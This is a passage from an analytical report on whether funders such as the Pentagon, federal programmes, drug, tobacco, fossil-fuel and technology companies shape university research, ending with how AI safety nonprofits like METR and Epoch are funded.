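If civilian agencies had quickly replaced all the lost money, publications and PhDs should not have fallen. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it supports the conclusion that replacement was incomplete without showing how much of the lost money civilian agencies replaced.

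*William A. Bardeen*, a 2026 biography of the theoretical physicist, whose father held Navy contracts, reports that many university groups lost their military funding and scrambled for support from the NSF and the Atomic Energy Commission. Those agencies could not take on all these groups at once, and money for university posts became very tight. A delay of a few years matters little to a tenured professor, but a young physicist whose contract runs out in the meantime may have to leave. This would explain why the economists found the effect on careers among early-career scientists.

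The movement of scientists could also explain the rise and fall of defence patents. A physicist who leaves a university for a defence company takes her knowledge with her, so the company may soon have more inventions based on recent science. But universities were also training fewer PhDs, and fewer of those PhDs joined the defence industry. On this explanation, patents fell once companies had used what the first arrivals knew, because too few younger scientists followed. Gross and colleagues' finding about PhDs supports this account but does not rule out others, such as changes in what the Pentagon bought from companies.

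Someone who wanted less military technology could see this as a slow success for the withdrawal, although in the short run research moved to companies and produced more defence patents. The result also supports the argument that funding influences a field mainly through who enters it.

The finances of American science were worsening at the same time. *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026) recounts how the postwar funding boom in physics ended abruptly at the close of the 1960s. The economists' comparison subtracts any slump that affected every field equally. But the fields closest to the Pentagon may also have been hit harder by the wider slump, which would distort the comparison. Physicists and engineers, for example, also depended on NASA, whose spending was falling as the Apollo programme ended, while biologists had funding from the NIH.

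Comparing departments within one field helps with this problem. If two physics departments went through the same national slump but one had relied far more on the Pentagon, the slump cannot explain the difference between them. However, the more dependent department may have grown faster during the boom and so had further to fall. The comparison with other countries is harder to interpret because European and Japanese science was catching up with American science anyway.

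The 1970 starting point may also make the estimates too small. Pentagon contracts had peaked in the late 1960s, so a scientist who had already lost one by 1970 would count as unexposed.

### Sudden cuts to narrow programmes

In 2004 the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason it gave was that companies were spending more on university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) begins with this example and tests the underlying assumption that corporate money can replace lost federal money.

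They used accounting records from 22 universities for 2001 to 2017, which list every employee paid from a research grant and the grant's funder. They linked these people to tax records, patents and PubMed, a database of biomedical publications. They then searched the federal government's catalogue of funding programmes, some as narrow as "Cardiovascular Diseases Research", for programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year, later returned to its old level, and had not changed by more than 30% in either of the two years before the cut.

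The sample has 61 programmes with a sudden cut and 210 without one. A researcher counted as affected if more than half of her funding came from one of the 61 before its cut. About 1,300 people were affected, and about 16,700 formed the comparison group. The estimates control for differences between lead researchers and for anything that happened to a particular department at a particular university in a particular year, such as a bad year for chemistry at Michigan.

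The cuts were temporary, which matters to the argument because an agency that had lost faith in a field would probably not have restored the money within three years. Babina and colleagues think most of the cuts had political causes, such as Congress reserving part of an agency's budget for unrelated projects, which forced the agency to find savings. Before the cuts, the affected researchers also had funding, patents and publications similar to those of the other researchers.

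| Outcome | Average before any adjustment | Estimated effect of a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's federal funding | 80% of research money | −28% |
| Researcher's private funding, in fields that get any | 13% of research money in the whole sample | +29% |
| Researcher's total funding | | −14% |
| Biomedical publications per year | 0.30 per person | About −15% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 0.23% | Roughly doubled |
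| Chance of working at a new high-tech firm in a given year | 0.23% | About −80% |
| Chance of working at a university | About 50% | About −30%, relative to the average |

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the lost federal money other sources replaced. With the average funding mix for the whole sample, a research group with $100,000 a year gets about $80,000 of it from federal sources and $13,000 from private ones. A 28% fall in federal money costs the group about $22,000, and a 29% rise in private money brings in less than $4,000, or about a sixth of the loss. If total funding falls by 14%, the group is $14,000 short, which suggests that all sources together replaced a little over a third of the lost federal money. The percentages come from separate estimates and the private figure applies only to some fields, so the true share could lie outside this range. But the government's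 hope that companies would fill the gap was clearly too optimistic.

The programmes recovered within three years, but the researchers' own federal funding did not. A laboratory without money for two years loses its students to other projects and may turn to a different sponsor, so it cannot simply resume when the programme reopens. The increase in patents began in the second year after a cut and lasted for at least five years. Other evidence also suggests that the cuts were the cause. Researchers who had recently won a grant, and so did not need a new one, showed no effect, and neither did laboratory staff who don't choose research topics.

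The results for startups and patents depend on very few people. At the average rate, about three of 1,300 researchers would work at new high-tech firms in a given year, and an 80% fall would leave fewer than one. The number with a patent in a given year would rise from about three to about six. These effects are larger than chance alone would likely produce, but a few unusual careers could change the percentages considerably. The startup measure also counts anyone who works at a high-tech firm in its first year, whether or not they founded it.

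The publication result involves many more papers, but its year-by-year pattern is noisy, and Babina and colleagues advise caution about the average. PubMed also leaves out most of physics, computer science and engineering. A university that refuses military money would lose funding mainly in those fields, so the 15% figure is a weak guide to what would happen to its publications. There is firmer evidence that the loss was concentrated among papers that were more basic, received more citations and appeared in more prominent journals.

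Babina and colleagues also calculated the effect of the average cut if every American university researcher reacted in the same way. In a year, there would be about 27,000 fewer biomedical publications (4% of the national total), 2,200 more patents (1%) and 1,000 fewer high-tech startups (2.4%). They offer these figures to indicate scale, not as a forecast, since the 22 universities may not be typical.

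### Why patents rose when money fell

Babina and colleagues considered three explanations for why researchers with less money produced more patents, and think all three may contribute.

One possible explanation is that a laboratory with less money does less research. That would explain the missing publications, but then patents should have fallen too. Another is that federal agencies are more willing than companies to pay for basic research, so a laboratory that loses federal money turns to applied work. This is consistent with the patent results and the loss of basic papers. But applied work should also lead to more high-tech startups, and those fell sharply.

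Babina and colleagues favour an explanation based on the contracts that come with private money. Federal grants generally come with no contract about who owns the results, whereas companies negotiate such contracts when they pay for university research. The contracts the researchers examined gave the sponsor broad rights to inventions. Suppose a doctoral student develops a new sensor. With a federal grant, she can publish the design or start a company to sell it. If a firm paid for the work, it will probably want to patent the sensor in its own name, and she may not be able to use her invention without its permission. Replacing federal funding with private funding can therefore lead to more patents, fewer startups and perhaps fewer papers.

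Patent records support this account. More than 40% of the patents owned by private firms belonged to a company that had funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected from random matching. The additional patents also tended to receive fewer citations and influence a narrower range of later inventions, as one would expect if sponsors patent results that matter mainly to themselves.

This evidence shows that sponsors often own what they pay for. It is less conclusive about how much of the change came from contracts, because the cuts reduced total funding and raised the private share at the same time. Separating the two effects would require data on researchers whose private funding rose while their federal funding stayed the same. The "private" category also includes non-profit organisations, whose terms may differ from those of companies. Still, neither of the other explanations accounts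 for patents and startups moving in opposite directions, so the contracts probably explain a good part of the change.

If this is right, a new funder may replace the lost money and pay the same people to run the same experiments, but fewer outsiders may be able to read or use the results. A list of projects would not show this change.

### The limits on stem-cell money

Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can develop into any kind of tissue. Researchers grow them as cell lines, populations that keep dividing in the laboratory. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for work only on lines that already existed. Scientists could still legally create new lines with non-federal money. The limit lasted until 9 March 2009.

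Furman and colleagues used citations to measure the effect of the limit on American stem-cell research. They took the field's core papers from a 2001 NIH report and traced every later paper that cited them, because scientists normally cite the work they build on. They did the same for the founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was a breakthrough of the same period but was not subject to the policy. They then compared the two fields, in the United States and abroad, to estimate what American stem-cell research would have been without the limit.

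American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States caught up from 2004 to 2007. Furman and colleagues found that researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, unlike those at other universities, and that papers written with foreign partners were less affected than purely American ones. They concluded from conversations with stem-cell researchers that elite institutions had found other sources of money, and that some scientists had worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

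In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) reached the more reassuring conclusion that, after an early lag, the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They compared 1,847 publications on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 with more than 60,000 on other stem cells and nearly 14,000 on RNA interference. Americans took part in 34% of the embryonic work, 29% of the other stem-cell work from the same years and 34% of the work on RNA interference.

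Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the five years after the first major study appeared in 1998, so the years of the worst shortfall barely affect a count that runs to 2010. Furman and colleagues counted the larger group of papers that built on the core research and looked at the early years separately. Both teams describe a dip and then a recovery.

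Other countries' shares also matter. Vakili and colleagues sorted countries by whether their laws and customs allowed the research. Countries such as Germany and Japan constrained it, while Britain, China and Israel had more flexible policies.

| Share of publications | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
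| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| American papers per 100 from flexible countries | 63 | 67 | 92 |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. When Germany and Japan publish little on a subject, every other country's share rises, so a steady American share of 34% can hide a loss. Compared with the flexible countries alone, American scientists published about a third less on embryonic stem cells than their record in RNA interference would predict, but only about 6% less than their record in other stem-cell research would predict. The size of the effect depends on which field is the better comparison. RNA interference is less closely related to embryonic stem cells, but scientists who gave up embryonic cells were less likely to move into it than into other stem-cell research.

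The flexible countries are also an imperfect comparison, because the American policy may have encouraged their research. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. If those countries did more research because the United States was holding back, the ratio would fall even if American scientists had lost nothing.

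Vakili and colleagues also traced replacement money to American states, which spent $250 million on this research in 2007 alone. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey had started funding it in 2005 or 2006, and Maryland and New York followed in 2007 or 2008. Publications rose quickly in the first five states and declined in the states that never offered money. California ended up with 30% of the publications and Massachusetts with 12%. These states already had strong universities, so state funding did not cause all of the difference, but the three groups of states had followed similar paths until about 2007.

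That date suggests that state money did not start the recovery, which Furman and colleagues place in 2004. Private money at elite universities and work with foreign partners are more likely explanations for the early years. For a stem-cell scientist at a lesser-known university in a state without a programme, the federal limit may have ended the work, even though the national total recovered.

Almost 30% of American papers on embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Americans worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, while the ratio in the two comparison fields was 1.5. This looks like partial relocation, in which an American scientist stays on a project while a colleague in Britain or Israel does the part that federal money cannot support.

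The policy did reduce the work it was aimed at. Vakili and colleagues report a 2014 study by Moon and Cho that looked separately at derivation, the creation of new cell lines from embryos. American scientists fell about 6% further behind in derivation than in the field as a whole. Derivation made up less than a tenth of all publications, so this hardly affected the total. Americans also collaborated more with countries that had flexible policies in derivation than in any other part of the field. If the policy's aim was to keep federal money away from the destruction of embryos, it largely succeeded, but much of the work continued with funding from other sources.

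Constrained countries, which usually banned research on these cells rather than only restricting its funding, produced 11% of the publications, less than half their share in either comparison field. Germany produced 4%, compared with 8% of publications in other stem-cell research. Scientists there could not avoid the ban by finding another sponsor at home. Some may also have shared their country's objections, which would have kept output low even without a law.

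### When the recipient is the one who refuses

In all these cases, a funder withdrew its money or set conditions on it. Under a source restriction, the recipient refuses money still on offer. This difference is the main reason for caution in applying the results to such restrictions.

When the Pentagon cut research funding in the 1970s, a physicist who lost a contract at one university could not easily get the same contract at another. If a single university refuses defence money, the ministry can offer the grant to another university, so one refusal would not cause the nationwide losses that Gross and colleagues found. Those findings would be more relevant if most universities refused at once, although even then the ministry could fund companies instead, as happened in Japan.

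A single laboratory that gave up its defence grants would also face less competition for replacement money than groups did in the early 1970s, when many were applying to the same civilian agencies in the same few years. It could also choose its timing, for instance by letting existing grants run out while it looked for new sponsors, whereas Babina and colleagues studied people whose funding fell suddenly. Choosing the timing helps less when the sum is larger. MIT could do so in 1969 and still found nobody to replace the Pentagon's money at its Instrumentation Laboratory.

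Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work hardest to get around a funding rule when the field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the rule's purpose. All three conditions held for embryonic stem cells, so research in that field probably recovered about as quickly as one can expect. Researchers who voted for their university's ban might instead accept the loss of a project, which a study of scientists who opposed a restriction would not predict.

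The surprise also makes these studies credible. Because researchers did not choose the cuts, those affected were reasonably similar beforehand to those who were not. Universities choose their own bans, so comparing universities with and without bans would probably show smaller losses than these cuts did, even if a ban would do just as much harm to a university that depends on the Pentagon.

The evidence on what new sponsors ask for applies more easily to researchers who give up funding voluntarily, because a company's contract is the same whether the researcher lost her previous funding or gave it up. A chemist who refuses defence money on principle and signs with a manufacturer instead could keep her work away from the ministry but no longer be able to publish all of it.

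## Research compared by who paid for it

Sudden funding cuts are rare, so most studies of how money influences research compare work paid for by different funders. These comparisons cover thousands of papers in medicine, nutrition, energy and other fields. They regularly find that research favors its sponsors' interests, but they seldom show whether the money caused this.

A funder can influence a study's question, result or conclusion. Suppose a soft-drinks company pays for research on obesity. It may steer the question toward exercise instead of sugar. It may influence the result, for instance by choosing a method that makes sugar's effect hard to detect. Or it may influence the conclusion, so that the summary describes the evidence as uncertain even though the data show harm from sugar.

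A university that refuses the company's money can protect its results and conclusions fairly well, because a company without a contract cannot edit drafts or withhold data. The university has less control over which questions it studies, because its next funder will have preferences too. The ban also covers only the university's own work, so if the company takes its exercise study elsewhere, much the same paper will enter the scientific literature.

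### Two histories that look the same

Suppose ten people study obesity. In one case, five have always worked on sugar and five on exercise, and the company gives grants to four of the exercise researchers. In the other, eight began with sugar and two with exercise. The company funds one of the two exercise researchers and offers grants that persuade three sugar researchers to switch to exercise.

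Both histories end with five researchers on each topic. All four people with company money study exercise, compared with one of the six without it. A comparison by funder would therefore give the same figures whether the company only selected researchers or its steering changed three careers. But a ban on company money would have very different effects, because only the second history has anyone who might go back to sugar.

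Telling the two apart requires knowing what the same researchers studied before they took the grant. Even that may not be enough, since a researcher may apply to the company because she has already lost interest in sugar. Funding cuts that researchers did not choose are therefore a cleaner test.

### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence on results and conclusions comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Its main measure is the risk ratio, which divides the share of company-sponsored studies with a given feature by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

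| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company studies would, a substantial but not overwhelming difference. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, states that company studies were "about 30 times more likely" to report such results, which mistakes an increase of about 30% for a thirtyfold one. The figure for harms comes from only four papers, and its interval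 is too wide to show whether sponsorship affects those results.

The reviewers found that company studies and other studies did not differ in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Company studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something standard checks of trial quality do not cover.

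One possible explanation is the choice of comparison. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by eight points, a placebo by two and a rival company's drug by nine. An honest trial will favour the new drug if it is compared with the placebo, but not if it is compared with the rival. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, an overview from 2006 found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, with another of the company's own drugs or with a different dose of the same drug. A placebo can be the right choice when no treatment exists. When one does, the sponsor can make a good result likely through its choice of comparison, without interfering with the data.

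Sponsors can also act later in the process. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the reviewers' other suggestions, including data analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review, told the National Academies workshop that sponsors had helped design 92% of 200 industry-funded trials. She also said that a company never published seven of its 19 trials of gabapentin for nerve pain. If most unpublished trials had disappointing results, a review of published papers will miss those results.

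Company trials might succeed more often partly because companies back better drug candidates. A company tests a drug on many patients only after earlier tests have gone well, while a public funder may try an old, unpatented drug that no company wants to pay for. The reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but this kind of comparison can't establish that sponsorship is the cause.

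Selection explains the mismatch between results and conclusions less well. A promising drug should produce good results, but its promise is no reason for the conclusion to go beyond them. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 company studies. This figure is based on only six papers, and its confidence interval nearly reaches 1, which would mean no difference, but it is the review's best sign that sponsors influence what authors write.

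### Which questions companies pay for

Alice Fabbri, Bero and colleagues searched for every study of how companies influence the choice of research questions. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes the 36 they found. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favour work on things they can sell. Medical companies, for example, fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies study single nutrients, which they can add to products, more than whole diets.

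One of the team's own studies looked for food companies that published enough detail about the research they funded. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars did. Over 40% of the projects concerned physical activity and about 10% concerned highly processed foods, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These figures show what the two companies chose to fund, but not whether the funding drew anyone away from research on sugar, because the scientists may already have been studying exercise.

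As with defence money, selection can still change a field by bringing people in. If a company pays for five extra exercise laboratories, there will be more papers on exercise and more experts for journalists to call, even if no researcher changes topic.

Ten of the 36 studies asked researchers about their experience, and these come closest to providing evidence of steering. Researchers with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers' opinions of industry's role were mixed and tended to correlate with whether they had accepted its money. The money may have changed their opinions, or people who already approved of industry's role may have been more likely to apply. *The 'snowball effect'*, which examines alcohol-industry funding early in researchers' careers, notes that little research exists on why people seek such grants, perhaps because the subject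 is sensitive.

The remaining seven studies used companies' internal documents, which, unlike a comparison of topics, show what the companies intended. Much of this evidence is about tobacco.

### How tobacco companies chose research

In 1954 the biggest American cigarette companies set up a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund science. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* credits the idea to John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, who persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. By 1986 the council reported that it had spent more than $130 million and that this had led to nearly 2,600 papers.

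Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project*, lawyers usually decided on grants, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous. They funded research into alternative causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets.

Research paid for by the council could be sound and still help the companies. Dunnington (2025) recalls that Eleanor Macdonald, an epidemiologist at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas, received council money for a widely cited book on cancer rates in Texas by type, ethnic group and place. The council then used the book to promote the idea that many things besides cigarettes cause cancer. That idea is true, and Macdonald may well have wanted to write the same book anyway. The companies benefited from the book's subject, so checking its methods would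 not have revealed the benefit.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, created by three tobacco companies in 1988, also allows a rare comparison within a single funder. Scientists reviewed and chose some of its projects, while tobacco executives awarded others directly. Barnes and Bero found in *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) that the projects awarded by executives were more likely to concern secondhand smoke, to support the industry's position and to help the industry argue against smoking bans in public places.

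The same companies paid for both groups of projects, so the difference came from who chose them. This is strong evidence that the companies selected research for their own ends, though the executives may have found scientists who already doubted that secondhand smoke was harmful. The difference also suggests that independent peer review could protect the choice of questions without a ban. Barnes and Bero were less optimistic, because they thought the companies might be paying for the peer-reviewed projects to gain credibility and draw attention to other indoor pollutants. Bero told the National Academies workshop that these projects examined topics such as fumes from carpets and whether office plants improve the air.

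Conclusions differed even more sharply by funder. Bero and a colleague analysed review articles on secondhand smoke and found that only the sponsor, not the topic, year or peer-review status, predicted a review's conclusion. Industry-sponsored reviews were "almost 90 times more likely" to find no harm. The figure must be a ratio of odds, which is much larger than a ratio of probabilities when nearly all of one group reaches a conclusion and few of the other do. The gap is still very large, but the companies had also been recruiting favourable authors. *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* describes an international programme in which tobacco lawyers trained and managed scientists to support the industry's position.

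The same article describes how British American Tobacco funded and promoted a liver foundation in Beijing to shift attention from smoking to liver disease. The company only needed to make liver disease more prominent, without changing any scientist's views or topic.

Tobacco companies also used the universities' names. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported. A ban on the money would have kept a university off that list and withheld its endorsement, even if its research had stayed the same.

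### What changed at universities that refused tobacco money

The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Ongoing Relationships Between the Tobacco Industry and Universities* names the University of Sydney as the first to reject tobacco funding, in 1982, and notes that few others followed. A BMJ blog post reports that a Swiss campaign documented 29 partnerships between tobacco companies and 16 academic institutions from 2019 to 2024.

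Some universities gained access to other money by refusing tobacco grants. When the faculty of Harvard's school of public health voted to reject such grants, the school became eligible for a $2.5 million fund that the American Legacy Foundation had reserved for schools of public health with that policy, The Harvard Crimson reported. The 1998 settlement between the tobacco industry and 46 states had created the foundation. In 2004 the American Cancer Society announced that it would stop funding individual researchers who took tobacco money, according to Times Higher Education's *Tobacco funds carry a penalty* (2004). The society was supporting 774 projects worth some $350 million, so a cancer researcher could lose far more by taking tobacco money than by refusing it.

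This is an unusually favourable setting for a source restriction, because most universities that refuse defence money don't become eligible for a special civilian fund in return. Even here, some research groups could lose funding. During the tobacco dispute, Ohio State University had to choose between two grant proposals. Rosol, an official there, said in a university statement that refusing both would have ended support for "both of these excellent research groups".

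Accepting a sponsor's money can also change who works at a university. The University of Nottingham announced in December 2000 that it would take £3.8 million from British American Tobacco for a centre on corporate social responsibility. A cancer research team decided to relocate, according to *Universities and tobacco money* (Cohen, 2001). The team presumably continued its research at its new university, but Nottingham lost the people most likely to study the harm its sponsor caused.

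In 2007, the University of California's governing board, the Regents, adopted a rule that forbade academic units to ban tobacco money outright but required a scientific committee to review every proposal. The rule's text, published by the Regents, also required the head of each campus to give a written decision with reasons, and the university's president to report each year on how many proposals researchers had submitted and how many won funding. Only two remained on the list in the October 2012 report, according to UCSF (2013), the university's San Francisco campus.

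Researchers may have avoided the scrutiny, feared losing cancer-charity grants or found that the companies had lost interest. The required reports can't distinguish these causes because they cover proposals to tobacco companies, not what the same researchers did once the money stopped. A follow-up of the people named in the early reports could show whether they kept working on the same topics, which would be better evidence about tobacco bans than any count of refused grants.

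### Academics with NASA contracts

Government agencies also want particular results. *The Effect of Government Contracting On Academic Research* (Goldfarb, 2001), a working paper later published as a journal article, followed 221 university researchers funded by NASA's aerospace engineering programme in 1981. NASA wanted useful engineering, whereas universities reward papers that other academics admire. Goldfarb measured each researcher's publications and citations, then checked who was still in the programme in 1988.

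By then 79% had left, about 175 of the 221. At a steady rate, one in five would have left each year. The results suggest that staying with NASA somewhat damaged researchers' academic reputations, and that this led them to look for less restrictive funding.

Goldfarb followed the same people over time, which gives better evidence of steering than comparing separate groups would. If NASA had only been picking academics whose work already suited it, there would be no obvious reason for their reputations to suffer. But researchers were not assigned to stay or leave at random. The most productive may have left first because other funders wanted them, in which case those who stayed would have looked weaker whatever NASA asked them to do. Goldfarb corrected for this with a statistical model of who left, so the correction depends on how accurate that model is.

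Some researchers may also have left because NASA found them unsuitable and dropped them. Goldfarb found that the programme had difficulty identifying researchers who would produce relevant knowledge.

A university that refused this money in 1981 would have ended funding that about four in five engineers stopped receiving within seven years anyway. The ban might have improved their academic records if they had found a less demanding sponsor. Babina and colleagues found the opposite after sudden federal cuts, when researchers published less and relied more on private money. The two findings are consistent if the terms of the next grant matter most, so that researchers gain by moving to a less restrictive funder and lose by having to move to a more restrictive one.

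### Energy centres and natural gas

Many universities have energy policy centres, and some receive large donations from oil and gas companies. In *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, the economists Almond, Du and Papp (2022) analysed reports from 26 energy policy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used a program called VADER to score how positive or negative the language was in 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned energy sources.

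Centres with heavy fossil-fuel funding wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and their tone on gas was about as positive as that of the gas industry's own associations. Centres less dependent on such funding wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Reports and tweets from the fossil-funded centres were also more positive when they mentioned the companies that funded the centres.

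Jason Bordoff and the economist Geoffrey Heal disputed this in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). Bordoff is the founding director of Columbia University's energy centre, one of those criticised, and Almond also works at Columbia. They pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence, not the view of gas it expresses. It gave a strongly positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." About a third of the 1,556 items from Columbia's reports were tables, page headers and other text that didn't form proper sentences, and VADER rated almost 80% of these positive.

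They then asked ChatGPT to judge the attitude to natural gas in the same 1,556 items. It rated 24% positive, 65% neutral and 11% negative, while VADER had rated 68% positive, 16% neutral and 16% negative.

This is a serious criticism of the measure, but it doesn't remove the difference between centres. If VADER misreads every centre's reports in the same way, all the scores will be too high, but the gap between them may remain. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's sentences, so they could not tell whether the gap would shrink. Their criticism does weaken the finding about named companies, because the extracted text included acknowledgements, and a sentence thanking a donor for generous support would count as positive.

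Their objection about subject matter is stronger. Columbia's centre writes about geopolitics and energy markets, and a paper on Russian gas exports will use different language from one on emissions. According to Bordoff and Heal's *Comments on Almond et al*, the comparison groups included many centres that deal mainly with climate and sustainability, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and an association that promotes renewable energy. They did not include Harvard's Belfer Center, whose topics are closer to Columbia's.

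They also noted that the less fossil-funded centres were more favourable towards oil than the fossil-funded ones, even though most of the donors earn more from oil. If the centres were simply loyal to their donors, we would expect the reverse. The companies may care more about gas, which they have presented as a cleaner fuel for the transition from coal, but that is a guess made after seeing the result.

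Almond, Du and Papp also found that many centres gave no information about their funders. Only 23% of the reports that MIT, Columbia and Stanford published between 2009 and 2020 acknowledged their funding. If some of the centres classed as less dependent had undisclosed oil money, the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

The study does not claim that the donations caused the difference. A company may give to a centre because the centre's director already thinks gas is useful, and the director may have taken the job because the centre studies energy markets. In *Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, Columbia's centre describes its donations as general gifts that it can spend as it likes. If so, donors probably do not control projects directly, though a centre that hopes for another gift may still be careful. A better test would follow authors who moved between centres, or compare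 a centre's reports before and after its first large donation.

Campaigners already want universities and journals to treat fossil-fuel money like tobacco money, and Leiden University (2026) lists recommendations for doing so, including rules for journals and research funders modelled on the "tobacco-free" ones. There is much less evidence about the effects of fossil-fuel funding than about those of tobacco funding. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a review of thousands of articles about industry funding, only a handful of which dealt with oil and gas.

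### Technology companies and AI research

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla extended the comparison with tobacco to computer science in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They looked at 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, for four benefits that tobacco companies had gained from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over universities' decisions and events, influence over the questions individual researchers study, and contact with sympathetic academics.

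Their evidence on events is the most concrete. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, at least two of the companies had been top-level sponsors every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent tie to one of the companies. FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, took money from at least one of them in each of its first three years.

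Nearly every workshop could have an organiser with a company tie, as the Abdallas found, even if the companies had no influence over who took part. Suppose 40% of the people who might organise such a workshop have a tie to one of the companies, and each workshop has five organisers. The chance of at least one organiser with a tie would then be about 92%. The count shows how closely companies and universities mix in this field, but not that the companies shaped the workshops.

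The analogy with tobacco also lacks comparable documents from technology companies. Historians know what the tobacco grants were for because lawsuits forced cigarette companies to release their internal papers. The Abdallas accept that they cannot prove any such intention in technology companies, but argue that industry money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it. The evidence from medicine supports them on results and conclusions. However, computer scientists usually do not test a sponsor's product against a rival's to win a regulator's approval, so the effect may not be the same size in their field.

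Their evidence on conclusions includes leaked documents in which Google's public relations staff told the company's own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. A university that refused Google's grants would still be exposed to this pressure, because its professors could write papers with Google employees. To protect conclusions in AI research, a rule would have to cover joint papers and part-time company jobs as well as grants.

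The Abdallas doubt that disclosure is enough. They quote the argument that medicine should end or severely limit its commercial relationships, because a disclosed conflict of interest is still a conflict. Bero similarly said at the National Academies workshop that disclosure helps people study bias but does not remove it. Google itself relied on the idea that funding matters when it dismissed a campaign group's criticism on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, was paying the group.

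AI differs from the fields in earlier studies in the role patents play. Work (2016) notes in *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* that patents and licences are not an important way for computer science to move from universities to companies. The contracts that Babina and colleagues blamed for the rise in company-owned patents may therefore matter less in AI, and a sponsor's influence over topics and wording may matter more.

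In 2016, Work interviewed 12 machine-learning researchers in universities and companies for a dissertation. Most would take part only if it withheld both their names and their employers. Such caution limits what interviews can show about any sponsor. Researchers who depend on defence contracts have at least as much reason to be guarded, and what they say about taking military money may differ from what they would do if offered a grant. Japan's application counts avoid that problem because they record what researchers did.

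Government money seems to have affected which topics AI researchers pursued. By the late 1960s, American and British public funding for AI had reportedly begun to decline, partly because projects had not met their ambitious goals. Most researchers dropped neural networks, the approach behind today's deep learning, in favour of programs that followed explicit rules. The loss of money was not the only cause, because neural networks also needed more computing power than anyone had. Their revival in the 1980s came largely through a new generation of researchers from several disciplines, so a study that followed only established researchers would have missed much of it. This agrees with the evidence that money changes a field mainly through the people who enter it.

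A study could now apply Popp and colleagues' method to AI researchers who switched between public grants and company or military grants, in either direction. This would be harder in AI than in energy research because a professor can have a public grant, a company post and free computing time from a third sponsor all at once, and all three may contribute to the same paper.

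## Funding rules at AI safety organisations

AI safety organisations study the risks of systems that a few companies build. Those companies could fund the research, and they also control what researchers need, such as unreleased models, training records and staff who know how both work. An organisation that refuses a company's money may therefore still need its permission for access, but most written rules in the field cover only funding.

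### Who pays

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It lists foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the British government's AI Security Institute among its donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not list the amounts donated, but it was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

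Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, lists donations of $70,000 or more in *Our funding*. Those with a stated amount total about $50.1 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million (96%) of this, including a $22.7 million grant in October 2026. The other donors gave about $2.2 million in total.

About 93% of Coefficient's funding for Epoch came as general support, which Epoch can spend as it chooses, so Coefficient has little opportunity to steer individual projects. But Epoch would have to shrink drastically if Coefficient stopped funding it, and Epoch's managers presumably keep that in mind.

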